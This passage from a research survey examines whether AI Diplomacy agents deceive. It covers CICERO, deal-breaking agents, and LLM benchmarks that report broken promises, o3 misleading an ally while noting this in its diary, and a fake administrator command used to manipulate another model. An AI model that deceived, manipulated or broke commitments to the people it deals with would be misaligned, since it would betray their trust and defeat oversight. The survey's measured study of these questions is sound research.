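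CICERO's calculations also include little penalty for breaking a promise. It does not estimate how its messages will affect a relationship over the rest of the game, so Lerer's reason for abandoning lies applies to broken promises too. The anchor policy only slightly favors moves that fit the conversation. Otherwise, CICERO "always tries to maximize its own score," as Noam Brown put it in an answer for MetaAI_Official.

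Promises about later turns are even less reliable. To save time, CICERO plans only the current turn. For later turns, a model predicts what moves people would discuss in that particular conversation, given the current plan. Its predictions in a friendly conversation with England can therefore differ from its predictions while conspiring with Germany, and no later step reconciles them. This may have happened in the North Sea. If the attack was still a turn away, CICERO could have promised England protection without having planned either the protection or the attack. If it had already chosen to attack that turn, the promise contradicted its plan and the filters failed to block it. The plans behind the messages would show which explanation is right.

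The filter meant to catch contradictions is similarly limited, because it checks a draft only against CICERO's own move for the current turn. Even there, it missed about a third of the contradictions in Meta's test. The language model may also be least reliable when CICERO is about to attack the person it is writing to. People rarely announce such attacks, so the model had few honest examples to learn from, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that hostile plans sometimes took it outside its training data.

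The value filter creates a more deliberate problem because it is meant to reject drafts that would give away an attack. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where players shouldn't reveal that they are about to play rock. Withholding a plan is different from lying about it, but the filter scores drafts by their effect on the recipient, so a draft that leaves the victim unprepared does well whether or not it is accurate.

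Finally, intents contain orders but no reasons or personal facts. The language model therefore made up CICERO's explanation to Russia, writing what a person might say after such an attack rather than reporting anything from the planner. It made up the girlfriend in the same way. Meta's list of about 100 blocked words and phrases could not cover every excuse.

### Was it deception?

Whether CICERO was honest depends partly on whether deception requires intent. Wongkamjan and colleagues start from a definition in earlier Diplomacy research, where lying means saying something you know is false to try to deceive the listener. The closest thing CICERO has to such knowledge is its current plan. By this standard, agreeing to the demilitarized zone was not a lie if CICERO planned to respect it at the time. The North Sea promise may have been a lie. The message about a girlfriend hardly qualifies,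 since CICERO had no information about a personal life that the message could contradict.

Park and colleagues define deception without referring to what an AI system knows or wants. A system deceives if it regularly leads others to believe falsehoods while working toward some outcome other than truth. This definition is practical, because England was equally exposed whatever CICERO intended. But the outcomes they have in mind include imitating text as well as winning games, so a language model's habitual errors can count as deception, and an invented girlfriend falls into the same category as a planned betrayal. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), draws on research into animal signals and requires that the false belief benefit the system. This requirement fits the North Sea case more clearly than the girlfriend excuse, unless the excuse made the player trust CICERO more, as Park and colleagues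 suggest it might have.

*The evolution of deception* separates agents with deceptive intent from agents that "just learn a deceptive policy and mindlessly apply it." CICERO does not fit either description well. Its language model may have picked up misleading phrases from human players, but no stage of training rewarded it for fooling anyone, because self-play involved no messages. Instead, the value filter that Meta's researchers had designed selected messages for useful effects during play. So the evidence that CICERO misled people is stronger than the evidence for Park and colleagues' claim that it learned to do so despite its designers' efforts.

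The experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study claims current AI systems are already capable of tricking and manipulating* (2024) also disagreed about responsibility. Michael Rovatsos, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, objected that AI systems have no concept of deception and that backstabbing is a normal part of Diplomacy. Players should, however, know that they are facing an AI and that it can bluff. The people in CICERO's league knew that opponents might betray them, but not that one was a machine. Daniel Chávez Heras of King's College London thought that whoever sets a system's goals shares responsibility for its deceit, and was surprised that CICERO's designers had not foreseen this, or had not wanted to.

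### How often CICERO broke its word

Park told Courthouse News that CICERO had become "a master of deception." The best available count does not suggest that it was worse than the people it played. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken commitments, which they defined as moves that a player stated but left out of its final orders, whether or not it meant to deceive.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Rate |
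|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 53 of 6,960 | 0.76% |
| Human to CICERO | 63 of 5,151 | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 35 of 2,276 | 1.5% |

CICERO's rate was lower partly because it sent nearly twice as many messages per seat as the humans did. Counting its messages to other copies of itself, it broke nearly the same number of commitments per seat in each game as humans did, about 1.3 compared with 1.4.

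The detector also makes many errors. Only 51% of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. It cannot detect false offers of alliance, and it looks back only one message, so it misses agreements that develop over a longer conversation. It would probably miss some of the behavior that Park and colleagues describe.

People nevertheless marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. They also admitted to lying more often to CICERO, in 273 of their messages to it (5.3%) compared with 45 of their messages to other humans (2.0%). But they were poor at detecting lies. They marked 162 messages from other humans as lies, and only five of these were among the 45 that the senders admitted were lies.

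## Diplomacy agents after CICERO, 2022–2026

CICERO's planner applied almost no penalty for breaking a promise. Weeks after CICERO appeared, DeepMind published experiments in which the other players penalized agents that broke promises.

### Deals, cheats and punishment

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, did without natural language. They took the no-press agents that Anthony and colleagues had trained and let them make formal deals about the coming turn. A deal limits the orders that two players may give. The agents used one of two protocols:

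- **Mutual Proposal** allows each pair of players only one possible deal, a peace. Neither may move into a province the other occupies or a supply center the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The peace takes effect if both propose it.
- **Propose-Choose** lets each player offer every other player a complete plan listing all the orders both would give. Each player then picks one plan from those it has made or received, and a deal exists only if both sides pick the same one. Greedy offers tend to fail because the recipient usually has better ones.

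To find a good deal, an agent simulates the next turn under many possible deals and looks for a high value of

(Vᵢ − dᵢ)·(Vⱼ − dⱼ),

where V is a player's estimated chance of winning with the deal and d is its chance without one. This product, the Nash bargaining solution's measure of a deal, favors agreements that help both sides. Gains of three points each give 9, while gains of five and one give only 5.

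When the rules forced agents to keep their deals, agents that negotiated won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that used the same neural networks but didn't negotiate. When the only deals they could make were peace deals, they won up to 1.56 times as often.

Kramár and colleagues then made the deals non-binding, as in real Diplomacy. An agent they call a Conditional Deviator accepts a deal, assumes its partner will keep it, and looks for its own best move, even if that move breaks the deal. It won two to three times as often as agents that kept their deals.

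Two kinds of agent retaliate against a player that has cheated them. Binary Negotiators refuse all further deals with the cheat. Sanctioning Agents also try to make the cheat lose. They maximize Vᵢ − α·Vⱼ rather than Vᵢ alone, where Vᵢ is their own chance of winning and Vⱼ is the cheat's. The experiments used α = 1, so lowering the cheat's chance by a point counts as much as raising their own by a point. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won less often than the Sanctioning Agents did.

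A Conditional Deviator cheats for even a tiny gain, which provokes retaliation early and makes it easy to counter. Kramár and colleagues therefore tuned a more patient agent, the Learned Deviator, against six Sanctioning Agents. It keeps every deal until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. At its best settings, it kept 99.8% of its peace deals and won 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents. If every game had a winner, it would win about 14.5% of games, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. With Propose-Choose deals, it kept 99.7% and won 1.0% more often.

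Punishment therefore removed nearly all the profit from cheating, but some remained near the end of the game. The peace-deal games in which the Learned Deviator broke its word lasted an average of 101 turns, and it broke its word on turn 82 on average. It won 53% of these games.

Punishing also leaves the punisher somewhat worse off, so agents that kept learning might stop doing it. Kramár and colleagues found only a near-equilibrium, in which agents still had some incentive to change their behavior. Their agents could also detect broken deals more easily than CICERO's opponents could, because each deal specified which orders it allowed and the next turn showed whether a player had complied. Players negotiating in English can give vaguer assurances, about friendship or about what they will do in three turns' time, and there is no simple rule for detecting when they have broken those.

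### Welfare Diplomacy

In standard Diplomacy, one player's gain is always someone else's loss. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules so that all seven players could do well at once. Every winter, each player receives welfare points equal to the number of supply centers it holds minus the number of units it has. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

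This makes the game general-sum, meaning that the players' combined score depends on how they play. If together they own all 34 centers, they receive nothing in a year when they maintain 34 units but share 34 points if they disband every unit. However, a player without units cannot defend its centers, so disarming is safe only if the others will act against an aggressor.

Mukobi and colleagues proved that such a peace can hold on a simplified board with at least six players. Each player takes a neutral center and later disbands its units in an agreed winter. If anyone cheats, the rest take the cheater's centers. No player can gain by being the only one to depart from this plan, and disarming earlier gives everyone more points. The exception is when players disarm two years before the end, because a cheater can then seize undefended centers too late for the others to retaliate, much as the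 Learned Deviator waited until retaliation was weak.

Mukobi and colleagues scored groups of agents by Nash welfare, the product of the players' average points per year. They reported its seventh root, which puts the score on the scale of one player's points. A group of seven players who average three points each scores 3. If six average 3.5 and one gets nothing, the total is the same but the score is zero, so a group cannot score well by sacrificing one of its members.

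The agents were general-purpose language models prompted with the rules, the board and their past messages. In games among copies of the same model, GPT-4 scored highest. Claude 2.0 also did better than random play, but many of the others did not. The models date from 2023 and were tested on five games each, so the ranking is of historical interest only.

The test of whether a model could protect itself is more useful. The researchers built an exploiter that first played as GPT-4. Once the other players had ten or fewer units combined, or after three years, it switched to a no-press policy trained for conquest. When it held more than ten centers, or only two years remained, it returned to playing as GPT-4, disarmed and collected points.

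A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. The language models kept disarming even beside an obviously aggressive neighbor, and Mukobi and colleagues describe their output as "extremely dovish and credulous." High welfare scores among copies of GPT-4 had therefore depended on nobody attacking. The game remains in use, and *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) used a four-year version to test translation.

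### From failing against passive opponents to finishing games

CICERO was trained on tens of thousands of human games. Later agents used less Diplomacy data but still needed some training specific to the game. According to *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Richelieu learned through self-play, and DipLLM relied on limited fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). In early 2025, it was still unclear whether a language model could play full-press Diplomacy without any such training.

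*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first tested models on a task that should have been easy. Each model played France, without negotiation, against six powers that never moved or built units, and had 20 game years to reach 18 centers.

| Player | Final supply centers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 20 | Won in 7 years |
| Human | 20 | Won in 8 years |
| o1 | 18 | Won in 10 years |
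| GPT-4o | 19 | Won in 16 years |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | No win |
| GPT-4-turbo | 14 | No win |
| o3-mini | 13 | No win |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | No win |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 | No win |
| o1-mini | 8 | No win |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | No win |

Only three of the ten models won. Yao and colleagues then divided the seven powers among two to five models and ran each line-up once in silence and once with negotiation. OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest planners, finished with fewer centers in every game with negotiation. Its count fell from 27 to 15 with two models, from 20 to 10 with three, from 17 to 10 with four and from 15 to 4 with five. GPT-4o's count fell in the two-model game but rose in the other three.

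Yao and colleagues suggest that negotiation disrupted o1's reasoning, but o1 may simply have made friends and stopped expanding. In the four-model games, it attempted 64 attacks when nobody could talk and only 12 when they could, but the share that succeeded rose from 44% to 83%. A confused player would probably have made more failed attacks. In separate games, o1's messages urged peace about nine times as often as conflict. Its rivals may also have used the talks to combine against it. With one game per condition, there is too little data to tell which explanation is right.

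*Democratizing Diplomacy*, by Alexander Duffy, Samuel Paech and colleagues, appeared a few months later and took more care over how a model sees the game. For each unit, its software writes out:

- the neighboring regions, who controls them and which units are there;
- the nearest enemy units and unowned supply centers, with the route to each;
- the unit's legal moves and the units that could support them.

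The prompt also includes the model's goals, its rating of each rival from enemy to ally, and a private diary that carries its plans from one turn to the next. If a model still fails to give a valid answer after a retry, its units hold their positions.

With this help, models with 24 billion parameters finished whole games without fine-tuning, at about a dollar per game. The software replaces failed answers with default orders, so finishing is a modest achievement. In the main benchmark, each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score adds the years survived, the final center count and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 led with 41.2, and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small scored 31.1. Surviving until the 1925 limit appears to be worth 25 points, so Mistral-Small's score is equivalent to surviving with about six centers.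 An equal division among the seven powers would give each just under five.

Prompt wording strongly affected how the models played. Under the first set of revised prompts, Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% to 45.8%. The most aggressive version described the model's units as "conquistadors, not castle guards," and holds fell to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won three of ten games with the basic prompt and nine of ten with the aggressive one. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, an essay by Duffy, reports that among newer models, an aggressive prompt turned GPT-5 from a weak player into a strong one, while Claude Sonnet 4 did well without it.

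Some of the early failures probably came from how researchers presented the game to the models. The Devstral-Small result is the clearest evidence of this because the model stayed the same. Models also improved, but the two projects used different models, opponents and scoring, so it is impossible to say how much each change contributed.

Negotiation seems to have held back a strong player here too. In silent games, o3 beat the Chinese model Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With negotiation, the gap shrank to 0.65 points, which could easily have been chance. Duffy and colleagues had noticed that o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbors even when its army was large, and suspected it was reluctant to attack its friends. This fits o1's behavior in the four-model games, but two models are too few to establish a general pattern.

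### Persuasion and threats

In a separate test of persuasion, Duffy and colleagues created a position in which all six other powers rated Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to improve those ratings, using a method assigned in the prompt. Mistral-Small played the other six powers. An attempt succeeded if another power improved its rating of Turkey by at least one step.

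Lies worked 11% of the time and, like sincere apologies, did markedly better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The most effective trick, a fake command from an administrator telling the recipient to obey, worked 31% of the time. These results show that Mistral-Small was easy to manipulate, but not whether a model would choose to lie, since the prompt told it to. A friendlier rating also does not necessarily lead to friendlier orders.

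Duffy and colleagues also measured how aggressive messages were, using a program that detects emotion in text. Qwen3 became more aggressive as games went on, Kimi-K2 started out aggressive and leveled off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small stayed mild. In one game, Kimi-K2 ordered Italy, played by Devstral-Small, to withdraw two armies or face a "French boot on your throat." Italy complied, and Kimi-K2 later invaded anyway. Against o3, Kimi-K2 agreed to hand over Constantinople although it could have defended itself. Duffy and colleagues interpreted the difference as Kimi-K2 adapting to its opponent's strength, but they chose the two games as illustrations, and Kimi-K2's position differed between them as well as its opponent.

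### Did the models choose to deceive?

The best-known claims come from games that Duffy ran in June 2025 for Every, a technology publication. Every's *AI Diplomacy* said that the most successful models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray their fellow players." In one game described in *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?*, also published by Every, o3 led a coalition to stop Germany, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, while secretly keeping Germany alive, and then won. Claude models kept cooperating even when deception might have saved them.

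These anecdotes were picked because they were striking, but some are better supported than the accusations against CICERO were. The models kept private diaries, and Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* reports that o3 acknowledged in its diary that it had misled Germany. A diary entry written alongside a false message is much closer to evidence of intent than anything in CICERO's transcripts, though the entry is also generated text and may not reflect everything that determined the model's orders.

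The prompts published with *Democratizing Diplomacy* set world domination as the goal and instructed models to "expand aggressively," but did not instruct them to lie. After each negotiation, models also had to write down which moves they had agreed to and whether they intended to carry them out. Their answers make planned deception easier to detect, but the question also reminds them that they can break their word.

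*Democratizing Diplomacy* tried to count broken promises rather than rely on anecdotes. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in a model's messages, and another judged whether the orders that followed kept them. The table gives the share of promises each model broke in its eight games.

| Model | Non-aggression or protection | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
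| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues call these figures betrayal rates and suggest that the models avoid the commitments that would limit them most. Much of the pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that promises of support are harder to carry out. A model can keep a promise of neutrality mostly by leaving someone alone, but supporting someone requires a correctly written order for the right unit, and models without Diplomacy training often got support orders wrong. The first two columns are therefore better evidence of bad faith, and Kimi-K2's failure to keep almost half of its non-aggression and protection promises is hard to explain by mistakes alone.

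The judge may also have made mistakes. It counted phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as possible promises. Three GPT-4o judges with different randomness settings agreed on 84% of a sample, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance, and copies of one model can share errors. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), which looked for human deception in Diplomacy, found that a language-model detector flagged many truthful messages as deceptive. These rates also cannot be compared with CICERO's 0.76%, which is a share of all its messages to humans rather than of its promises.

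*SPIN-Bench* found that more than 98% of models' messages matched their declared negotiation strategy. A model judged whether they matched, and people who checked a sample nearly always agreed with its judgments. The figure measures consistency rather than honesty, since a message reassuring Germany counts as a match if the model's strategy is to reassure Germany before attacking.

More recent evidence comes from outside Diplomacy. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival states in a simulated nuclear crisis. Payne reports that they spontaneously signaled intentions they did not mean to follow. *When Agents Lie*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, uses repeated games that record a model's private intention, then its public announcement, then its action. These records can help tell whether a model planned a lie in advance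 or changed its mind, which is the central question in the argument over CICERO.

### The missing match

A limited search found no full-press Diplomacy scores for models released in 2026, no games between general-purpose models and CICERO, and no games that measured such models' strength against people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares how people and language models negotiate, but a model that negotiates like a person may not play as well as one.

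The latest scores found are for models from late 2025. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 60%, o3 at 58% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 57%. It does not define what the percentages measure, so they cannot be compared with CICERO's league score.
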